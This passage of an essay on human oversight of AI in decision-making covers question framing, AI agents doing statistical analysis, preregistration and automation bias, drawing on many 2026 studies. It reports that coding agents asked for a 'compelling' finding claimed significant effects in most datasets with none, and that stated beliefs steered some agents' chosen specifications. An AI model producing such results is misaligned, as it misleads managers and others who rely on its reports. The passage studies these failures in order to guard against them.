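Fischer's *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* gives an example from aviation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators and airlines reinforced cockpit doors and fitted locks controlled only from inside. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as intended. In Fischer's account, its designers had set out to keep intruders out, when the problem was to keep the cockpit under safe control whoever was in it.

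The case shows that good engineering cannot make up for a threat left out of the question. It does not show that the locked door was a mistake overall, because nobody can count the hijackings it prevented. Fischer also asks whether such stories depend on hindsight. It is fairer to judge a framing by whether the people who chose it looked for alternatives at the time and wrote down their assumptions.

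### Keeping options off the agenda

A question can be wrong by accident, but setting it also gives a person power over everyone who works on the answer. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American political scientists and sociologists disagreed about who ran the country's towns. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl studied concrete decisions and noted who got policies adopted and who vetoed them. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that this method misses a second face of power, which people exercise when they sustain values and procedural rules that keep certain issues out of public debate. If they succeed, researchers have no decisions on those issues to observe.

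One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples comes from Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. The mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a citizens' commission that neither initiated proposals nor vetoed his. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. They replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose.

The same doubt applies to a log of approvals and overrides. If a manager approves every list, her override rate is zero whether she considered the alternatives and agreed each time or never saw an alternative.

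Bachrach and Baratz also held that domination does not require a plot. Those who dominate may be unaware of it because nobody has seriously challenged their position. The idea can therefore apply to software. An agent can unintentionally keep home visits off a hospital's agenda if it produces a list of telephone calls that looks complete and nobody asks about anything else. The comparison is limited because Bachrach and Baratz were writing about people and groups whose interests an agenda can serve. An agent's omissions may serve nobody, or they may suit someone, such as a supplier who sells software for scheduling calls.

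Some managers report that alternatives do disappear in this way. For *The invisible hand of generative AI*, Cristofaro, Bañón-Gomis and Giardino (2026) surveyed 120 managers, each from a different small or medium-sized Italian company that already used generative AI in recurring decisions. In January and February 2025, the managers gave written answers to ten open questions that followed a decision from identifying the problem to reviewing the results. Cristofaro and colleagues coded the 1,200 answers for recurring themes and assigned them to seven phases.

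In the first phase, managers used AI to word the problem, compare ways of putting it and summarise the context. Their main worry was that once a team had settled on a plausible framing, assumptions, alternatives and concerns that did not fit it dropped out of the discussion. Cristofaro and colleagues call this "omission-by-framing". Managers mostly attributed it to speed and early agreement on a persuasive wording, and seldom to deliberate concealment. "The first framing usually shapes the whole discussion unless someone actively challenges it," one wrote. Similarly, AI could list more options than a team would have thought of, but another manager said that teams often stopped looking once one sounded convincing.

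One manager's company kept a "why-not" log as a remedy, recording the framings people had excluded, the assumptions they had rejected and the alternatives they had considered but not pursued. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, such a log creates a record where there would otherwise be nothing to observe. But people can only log alternatives that occurred to them.

These answers are self-reports, like the earlier interviews with top managers, and most come from people with advanced experience of AI, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Cristofaro and colleagues had no prompt histories or other records of behaviour, so they could not check what the AI systems had produced or whether the companies followed the routines they described. Each company had only one respondent, so nobody could contradict the manager's account. The log comes from a single respondent, and nobody tested whether it changed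 a decision. Teams settled on the first plausible framing long before AI, and without a comparison group the study cannot show whether AI makes this more common.

### Whether AI improves the question

An AI system could in principle do the opposite and supply the framings that a team has missed. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, tested this with 280 people who had design experience. Each participant received one of three awkward social problems and had to propose new ways of seeing it. In one problem, an office that traditionally ate lunch together had grown too large to agree on a restaurant. One well-rated answer treated the choice as a game in which colleagues earned points for joining outings and voting on the next one.

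Some participants worked alone. Others received ready-made framings from GPT-4o (a 2024 model), used it in a nine-step reframing process, or talked to it freely. Fifteen designers with a good understanding of reframing then rated the results without knowing how participants had produced them. The framings made with AI were neither more novel nor more useful than those made without it, however participants had used it. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as helpful. Of the 218 who used it, 93 described difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas were not new.

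Shin and colleagues also report that AI widened the gap between experts and novices. Among participants who used AI, experts (those who had done well on a quiz about reframing) produced framings about 13% more novel than novices did. There was no significant gap among participants who worked alone, but only 18 of them were experts, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap. The main result is firmer, though it is stronger evidence against a medium-sized benefit than against a small one. The experiment also used a model that is now far behind the best, and current models may well suggest better framings.

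Suggestions can also change what people notice. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which experts sorted material into categories with suggestions from a language model. The experts worked more than twice as fast, but their decisions moved towards the model's, and they overlooked several rare but important concepts. Hospital staff who sorted patients' comments using an AI system's list of causes could similarly miss an unusual cause of readmission.

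AI does better when a person knows what she wants but states it badly. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 requests for technical help from 27 people aged 60 to 87. One woman wanted to know why the wolf videos on her phone no longer rotated when she turned the phone sideways. Many requests left out essential facts, such as the device or the app, while others buried the problem in detail. Sharifi and colleagues had GPT-4o ask up to three follow-up questions about each request, gave it whatever answers the original conversations contained, and had it rewrite the request as a short search query. In a test on 48 requests, Google searches found a correct solution for 35% with the original wording and 69% with GPT-4o's wording.

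Forty-eight younger adults, acting as potential helpers, also found the new versions clearer. They said they understood 94% of the rewritten requests and 66% of the originals. That comparison overstates the AI's performance because it included only rewrites that experts had judged correct. Of all the rewrites, 6% were wrong and 25% were partly correct because they left out something essential or added invented details.

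The two experiments are compatible, because they gave the AI different jobs. The woman with the wolf videos had a settled goal, so the AI could be right or wrong about what she meant. Designers have to decide what the problem is, and several answers may be defensible. The hospital manager needs both kinds of help. An AI system can reasonably point out that "readmission" has no time limit in her draft, but she should decide whether to aim at risk or at benefit.

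Even a helpful rewrite can change a question without the person who asked it noticing. Sharifi and colleagues did not ask older adults to judge the rewritten requests, partly because they thought that whatever made the originals unclear would also make the new versions hard to assess. If they are right, the people who most need help stating a problem are also the most likely to miss that the AI has replaced it with another. Follow-up questions carry less of this risk because the person supplies the missing facts.

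### Starting without the AI

If early suggestions narrow what people consider, thinking before consulting the AI should help. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this with 393 people in the United States in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a settlement offer from a company that had contaminated the town's water. They received seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision. A chatbot based on GPT-4o could answer questions about the documents. Some participants had it for the first third of the task, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30.

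Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy they were, and lost points for faults such as invented facts. The average scores were:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people scored higher when they had the chatbot from the start than when they had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher. There is strong statistical evidence that the effect of timing depends on the time available. The evidence for differences within the 30-minute group is weaker, and none of the comparisons between pairs of conditions was significant for the essay score.

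The most informative comparison is between early and late access in the 30-minute group. Both groups had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, so only the order differed. Participants with late access made 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot had not given them than their 10-minute counterparts did, while those with early access made only 0.3 more. The early group seems to have made little use of its 20 minutes without the chatbot.

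Working alone throughout also had a drawback, because it left people's arguments more one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for the settlement and the number against it. With 30 minutes, the gap was 4.4 for people who never had the chatbot and 3.4 for those who had it at the end, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people in the late group had argued only against the settlement until the chatbot became available. They then added an average of two arguments in favour that also appeared in its replies.

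This is good evidence for consulting AI second when there is time, but it bears on framing only indirectly. Participants were given the question of whether to accept or reject an offer, and did not have to ask whether the council should be discussing a settlement at all. Scores also counted arguments, and more arguments do not guarantee a better decision. The case for writing a question unaided depends on whether early suggestions restrict people's questions much as they seem to restrict their arguments. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. Whether a reviewer should judge a finished answer before seeing the AI's view is a separate question.

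Software can enforce the order. Chen and Gero built six chatbots that deliberately made users work harder, and tested them on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One required users to draft a tentative answer after sending a prompt, before the chatbot replied. All six made people feel that the text was more their own than an ordinary chatbot did, but they increased the workload and the time taken. In a hospital, such a delay makes more sense at the few points where someone is about to define a task that will run for months than every time someone asks an AI system to fix a spreadsheet.

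A feeling of ownership is poor evidence that a person set the question. In the theoretical paper *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) distinguishes the experience of originating a decision from that of carrying it out, and argues that generative AI can increasingly influence people while they are still forming their decisions. In the experiment by Shin and colleagues, designers who used AI felt no less in control of the process than those who worked alone. In the settlement task, participants rated their own critical thinking much the same regardless of when they had the chatbot, even though their scores differed. To find out who governed a question, an organisation needs firmer evidence than the manager's impression, such as dated drafts or a scale recording who formulated the problem.

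### A procedure for the manager

Before she opens the agent, the manager should spend perhaps half an hour writing down the question, what she is trying to achieve, what she cannot change, the options she can think of and the result that would count as success. The options should include doing nothing and at least one that needs no AI. A ward nurse should write a separate page, because the manager may not know why patients come back. Italian managers in the 2026 study reported that AI had less influence when they came to a discussion with firm assumptions or objectives. Because this can protect a bad question from AI's influence as much as a good one, the manager's page is only a first draft.

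She then asks the agent for rival framings and tells it not to answer the question yet. She can ask what her draft assumes, which patients it would leave out, who would object to it, and what else the problem might be. It may be worth asking once with only her aim of cutting avoidable returns, and again with her draft, in case her wording steers the replies. If the agent offers to improve her question, she should compare the two versions word by word, because a change such as "help" to "identify" could turn a question about benefit into one about risk.

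Finally, she chooses a framing, signs it and records why she rejected the others. The reasons can be brief, but each should come with a condition that would make her reconsider. Her log might look like this:

| Framing | Decision | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom would a call help most? | Chosen | Nurses' time is what the hospital lacks | A trial finds that calls make no difference |
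| Who is most likely to return? | Rejected | High risk does not mean that a call will help | The trial finds that calls help high-risk patients most |
| Why do patients misunderstand their medicines? | Passed to the pharmacy | Better instructions might make many calls unnecessary | The pharmacy reports back in three months |
| How can the hospital keep beds free? | Rejected | It could reward turning ill patients away | Never as the main goal |

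The third row is the most valuable in this example, because nobody looking at a call list would have thought of it. In an emergency she may not have time for any of this, and the 10-minute results suggest she should then use the AI from the start. She can still write down the question she gave it, and return to the blank page before that question becomes routine.

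## Choosing the method and the tool

The manager has decided to ask whom a call would help most, but there are many ways to find out. Suppose that last year the nurses phoned some patients and not others, and she asks the agent to work out from the records whether those calls reduced readmissions. Somebody then has to make at least six choices:

| Choice | Options an analyst could defend |
|---|---|
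| Outcome measure | Any return within 30 days; unplanned returns only; days spent back in hospital |
| Sample | Everyone who went home; patients over 65; patients with a long-term illness |
| Control variables (what the analysis allows for, to compare like with like) | Age and diagnosis; those and earlier admissions; all of these and whether the patient lives alone |
| Model | A comparison of averages; a regression; matching each patient who got a call with a similar one who did not |
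| Threshold | A 5% risk of a false alarm; a 1% risk; a fall in readmissions large enough to justify the nurses' time |
| Result to report | The overall effect; the effect on one type of patient; an average of several analyses |

Three options for each of six choices give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Each combination is an analysis path, a complete set of choices leading from a dataset to a reported result. Some paths may indicate that the calls worked and others that they did not, even if nobody made a mistake.

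Human experts disagree in this way too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

If the manager does not make these choices, the agent will. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied how people use it and found that they decide what to build while the agent decides how to build it. That often works for software, because the user can see whether the program does what she wanted. In data analysis, the method can change the answer, and a wrong answer may look like a right one. Anthropic also found that knowing the subject helps people use the agent well more than coding skill does. So a manager who can't program may still be the right person to make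 some of the six choices, such as which returns to hospital should count.

More choices arise when an AI system produces some of the data, for example by reading discharge notes and judging which patients seemed confused. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many of them, including the model, the wording of the prompt, the settings that control randomness and the handling of failed replies. Each choice multiplies the number of possible combinations, and many of the choices have no obvious default.

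### Same data, opposite conclusions

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief can steer an agent's choices. They used four questions on which researchers have disagreed: the effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question they wrote two short statements of opposing beliefs and gave each statement to 20 agents, making 160 in all. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those working on the same question had the same data. Their instructions asked for a rigorous analysis without asking for any particular result.

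Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, or specifications, and used the results so far to decide what to try next. After the last round it picked one of its 100 specifications to report.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results, often with opposite conclusions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human research teams that had stated their views and analysed the same survey data. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it, by an average of 2.8 percentage points for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years to remove any real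 relationship. The agents' results still differed by 0.8 points, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

An AI reviewer running on another company's model read a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, and checked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, and Miao and colleagues based their results only on those. Three human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics also judged each report in a set of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass is not a strong guarantee of quality. But the AI reviewer passed similar shares of reports from both sides, so poor work on one side does not explain the gap.

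In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as they explored different specifications, and again when each agent selected one to report. Both steps contributed substantially on every question. For example, two agents found almost the same small negative effect of immigration. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls for them. A reviewer could defend either response. Pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure immigration by the yearly flow of migrants, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones.

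A manager who receives only the final report sees one specification out of 100. The report may describe its method accurately and the code may run perfectly, but however carefully she reads, she can't tell whether the other 99 agreed. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a colleague who wanted to keep the calls going could order ten analyses for under $17 and forward the most favorable one.

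She should therefore ask for the log as well as the report. Human analysts rarely record every specification they try and then discard, but software can save them all. The first round would be especially informative, because the agents' assigned beliefs had hardly affected it. If the reported effect is much larger than the early estimates, she can ask what changed in between.

### Stating a belief and asking for a result

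Three other papers from 2026 help show when an agent's results can be steered. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the red-card data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the immigration data 20 times each per prompt. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with newer models. They also simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding".

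| Study | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for a certain kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Results moved towards the belief on all four questions | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | Small | Agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than under a sceptical prompt |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No detectable change in estimates or verdicts | Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2; Codex in 5, up from 3 |
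| Gunsilius and colleagues | Clear in Claude Sonnet 4.6, absent in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna | Agents reported significant effects in 54% to 98% of datasets that contained none |

The papers disagree about whether an agent's assigned belief affects its results. The effect Miao and colleagues found was real for the model they used. Gunsilius and colleagues corrected errors in the published data file and ran the same prompts on Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 37 agents reported significant effects in the direction of their assigned belief. None of the agents on the two newer models did. Model age does not fully explain the difference, because Bertran and colleagues found only a small effect in models older than Sonnet 4.6. Their agents did not have to try 100 specifications and pick one, a requirement that may give a belief more chances to influence the result.

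Asking an AI for a compelling result is more dangerous than telling it what you believe. GPT-6-Luna ignored its assigned beliefs about immigration, but when asked for a compelling finding, it reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets that contained no effect. A manager who tells a recent model that she thinks the calls are working may do little harm, but if she asks for something impressive to show the board, she will probably get it whether or not the calls work.

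Checking the finished analyses helps only partly. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected a third of them, including a large share of the runs whose prompts had encouraged a search for support. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap in results between prompts but did not remove it.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that an agent's verdict can change even when its estimates stay much the same. Their strongest prompt told agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance, but the share of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. An executive who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence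 had reversed, and a check of the estimates alone would have revealed very little change.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Without the special prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes. With the prompt, only 8 did. Yet 18 of the 20 runs with the prompt concluded in favour of the hypothesis, including at least 10 of the 12 without a rule and at least 6 of the 8 with one. A rule the agent writes for itself seems to offer little protection against a prompt that asks for support, so the manager should write the rule herself before the agent sees any data.

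### The arithmetic of searching

A test with a 5% threshold will report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If an analyst runs k independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 40% for 10 independent tests, 64% for 20 and more than 99% for 100. An analyst who runs 20 such tests and reports the best one will usually have a statistically significant result to report, even if she carries out each test correctly.

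Real specifications are not independent. Two regressions on the same patients that differ by one control variable will usually be right or wrong together, so the second adds little to the chance of a false positive. If 20 tests always agreed, the chance would stay at 5%. If they formed four independent groups of five, and the tests within each group always agreed, it would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. For 20 related specifications, the chance normally lies between 5% and 64%.

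But an agent doesn't have to stop at 20. In the trials simulated by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agents could choose among nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. Testing every outcome once at each date would give a false positive at most about 60% of the time, and less in practice because outcomes such as employment and earnings move together. GPT-6-Luna could reach 98% because it could also change the sample and the control variables.

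A common safeguard is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The agents often did something like this without being asked, and three of them typically corrected for more than 300 tests. But none of the four used the corrected figure when reporting the significance of its chosen finding. The number of tests an agent runs also depends on what it sees in the data. One agent, analysing different random parts of the same minimum-wage dataset, counted from 6 to 194 tests. This count leaves out the tests the agent would have run if the early results had looked different, so the correction gives no reliable guarantee.

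### Fixing the analysis in advance

The simplest remedy is preregistration, which means writing down the analysis before seeing any results. If the plan allows only one test, the false-positive rate returns to 5%.

The manager's plan should settle all six choices in the table at the start of this section, along with the prompt, the model and the rule for reaching a verdict. Fixing only the quantity to estimate is not enough. Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with that quantity fixed in advance, and a gap remained between agents with opposing beliefs. Bertran and colleagues also specified the quantity in advance, and their agents' conclusions still varied widely.

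Preregistration has two main drawbacks. A plan can commit the hospital to a poor method, so a statistician and a ward nurse should read the plan first. Preregistration also prevents the agent from following up unexpected findings, which is one of the reasons to use an agent. The manager can partly avoid this by splitting the records. The agent explores one half freely and proposes a single analysis, which someone then runs once on the other half. Each half contains fewer patients, so the hospital is more likely to miss a small effect.

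Gunsilius and colleagues developed an alternative that lets the agent search first and corrects the result afterwards. They rerun the agent from the beginning on many random parts of the data. They then calculate how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable, divide this by how often it picks that analysis overall, and multiply the original p-value by the resulting ratio. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.) In one analysis of the immigration data, the ratio was 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5%.

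When the simulated programme did have an effect, though, fixing the test in advance worked better. A preregistered test detected a 6.2-percentage-point rise in employment 79% of the time, while the correction confirmed the agent's finding only about half the time. Preregistration had an advantage in this comparison because the fixed test measured the one outcome the programme directly affected. But the hospital would have a similar advantage, since it already knows it wants to reduce readmissions.

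The correction also takes hundreds of reruns for a single finding, and it covers only the agent's selection. It assumes that the researcher chose her prompt without looking at the data. If the manager keeps rewording her request until she likes the answer, she is also selecting among results, and rerunning the agent will not reveal that.

### Showing the spread

An analyst can run many analyses instead of choosing one and show all the results, which researchers call multiverse analysis. Miao and colleagues pooled the specifications that their agents had tried on the immigration data, added those of agents with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate and most of the rest a positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, the margin an analyst normally reports for chance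 variation in the data. For this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling did. The whole set cost about $100 to produce.

The spread can show which choices deserve a person's attention. In the immigration data, the choice between yearly flow and total numbers mattered most. If the hospital found that calls reduced unplanned returns but not returns of every kind, the manager could decide which of the two she cares about without needing to understand the regressions.

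She should not treat the paths as votes, however, because they all use the same records and can all be wrong in the same way. For example, last year's nurses may have phoned the patients who looked frail. If nobody recorded this, all 729 paths could make the calls seem less helpful than they were.

Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the m-value (short for multiverse value), for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. An ordinary p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result might vary with new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how the result varies with the analysis:

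m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths with a result at or below the reported one) and (share of paths with a result at or above it)

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 acceptable paths, and in 15 of them the calls reduce readmissions by at least as much as in the report. The m-value is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03, so the reported result is at the far edge of the range. Of the results the human teams reported on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' paths, about 5% would have.

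The m-value depends on the paths in the comparison. As Gunsilius and colleagues point out, adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme anti-immigration result look ordinary. A typical result can also come from selective searching. The analysis with the ratio of 2.42 had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the agent clearly favoured it when it looked significant. A low m-value does not prove that a result is wrong, because one careful analysis among many careless ones would also stand out. The manager can treat a low value as a reason to ask why the analyst took that path, but not to reject the result.

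### Whether to use AI, and which tool

All these remedies assume an agent is doing the analysis. The manager first has to decide whether the task needs AI at all, and the answer differs between predicting who will return and estimating the effect of a call.

Prediction suits AI fairly well. The hospital has thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and an AI model can find patterns in far more of the record than a nurse has time to read. Searching for a good model also does less harm here, provided that the hospital sets aside some patients' records and uses them only once, to test the model it finally chooses. It should test its existing risk score on the same patients. If they perform about equally well, the existing score is probably the better choice, because staff already understand it and no supplier can suddenly change it.

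Using past records to estimate the effect of a call is harder. Suppose 30% of the patients the nurses phoned last year came back, compared with 15% of the others. The nurses may have phoned the sickest patients, so the difference doesn't show that the calls doubled the risk. An agent can adjust for the illnesses in the record, but even a more capable one can't adjust for what a nurse noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

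A randomised trial, in which the hospital draws lots to decide who gets a call, avoids this problem. It would need about 330 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 20% to 12%. The main analysis is a subtraction, which anyone can do in a spreadsheet. Random selection also makes the choice of control variables much less important, because it tends to balance the groups on everything, including whatever the nurses notice. The nurses can't phone everyone, so drawing lots need not reduce the number of patients who get a call.

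This gives the average effect, but the manager wants to know whom a call helps most. She would need about four times as many patients to detect a difference in effect between two equal groups, if that difference is as large as the average effect. Comparing dozens of groups would also bring back the problem of searching. She could name one or two groups in advance, such as patients without a follow-up appointment, or she could have an AI model suggest groups from the first trial and then test the suggestion on new patients. AI can also look for gaps in the trial plan or errors in the records.

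If she uses an agent for the analysis, her choice of agent is partly a choice of method. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. Models also differ in how often they guess when they lack the information to answer.

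Good behaviour on one task does not guarantee it on another. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result in the minimum-wage data, three GPT models tended to choose analyses that gave significant results, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. But when there was no effect in the simulated trials, Sonnet 5.5 reported a significant one 74% of the time.

The hospital should therefore test an agent on its own data. It can shuffle the record of which patients got a call, which removes any real effect, and give the agent 20 shuffled copies with the exact prompt the manager plans to use. A sound analysis should find a significant effect in about one of them. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and would be a good reason to change the prompt, fix more of the analysis in advance or try a different tool. At the price Miao and colleagues paid per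 run, the test would cost about $34.

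## Checking whether the output can be relied on

The manager wants her trial to look separately at patients who went home without a follow-up appointment. Nobody keeps a list of them, so the agent reads 5,000 discharge notes and marks each patient "appointment" or "no appointment". Before she uses the marks, she needs answers to three questions:

- Is this output right? Somebody has to look at the patient's note or ring the clinic.
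- Is the system usually right on such cases? Somebody has to count its errors across many notes, and even a rate of 97% will not reveal which patients it got wrong.
- Would the reviewer notice if the output were wrong? The answer depends on the person who checks, so the agent's accuracy cannot settle it.

People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. A supplier's accuracy figure describes an average, perhaps on another hospital's notes. A nurse's signature is evidence about an individual mark only if she would have refused to sign a wrong one, and the signature doesn't show whether she would have. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 notes wrong and the nurse rejects only wrong ones. If she catches 90 of the errors, she approves 910 notes, of which 10 (1.1%) are wrong. If she catches only 20, she approves 980, of which 80 (8.2%) are wrong, which is little better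 than the 10% error rate without her review.

### Automation bias

In experiments, reviewers often show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Aviation researchers described it first, and it has since appeared in many other settings. A column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

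Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Although the radiologists could see the images throughout, the inexperienced ones rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and a real product might produce a smaller or larger effect.

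Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given sound recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

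The average covers all six cases, including three on which everyone received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Clinicians can also reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied the system's most serious alerts. The panel rated 91.8% of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these encounters and partly in another 57.3%, and the panel judged 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. A hospital that measures only how often its staff accept bad advice would miss this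 kind of mistake, and the break-even condition for review depends on both kinds.

### Cognitive surrender

A radiologist who defers to a wrong AI suggestion may still have looked at the image. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" for cases where a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. They distinguish this from using a calculator for a sum, where the person delegates one step and keeps control of the reasoning.

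Three experiments tested the idea with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles, and about two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong one on others.

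| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is stronger evidence of that influence. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

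The difficulty of checking doesn't explain these results well. Anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle with one line of arithmetic, and participants who followed a wrong answer apparently didn't try. In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A hospital would struggle to provide feedback that fast, since it takes 30 days to learn whether a patient has been readmitted.

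### Fluent explanations

People often treat a clear, confident explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. This is a poor guide with a language model, which can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Fluency could therefore strengthen automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The 162 participants, recruited online, reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and every model helped more often than it harmed. But on average across the models,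 participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of all cases, which is about 6% of the cases where their first answer was right.

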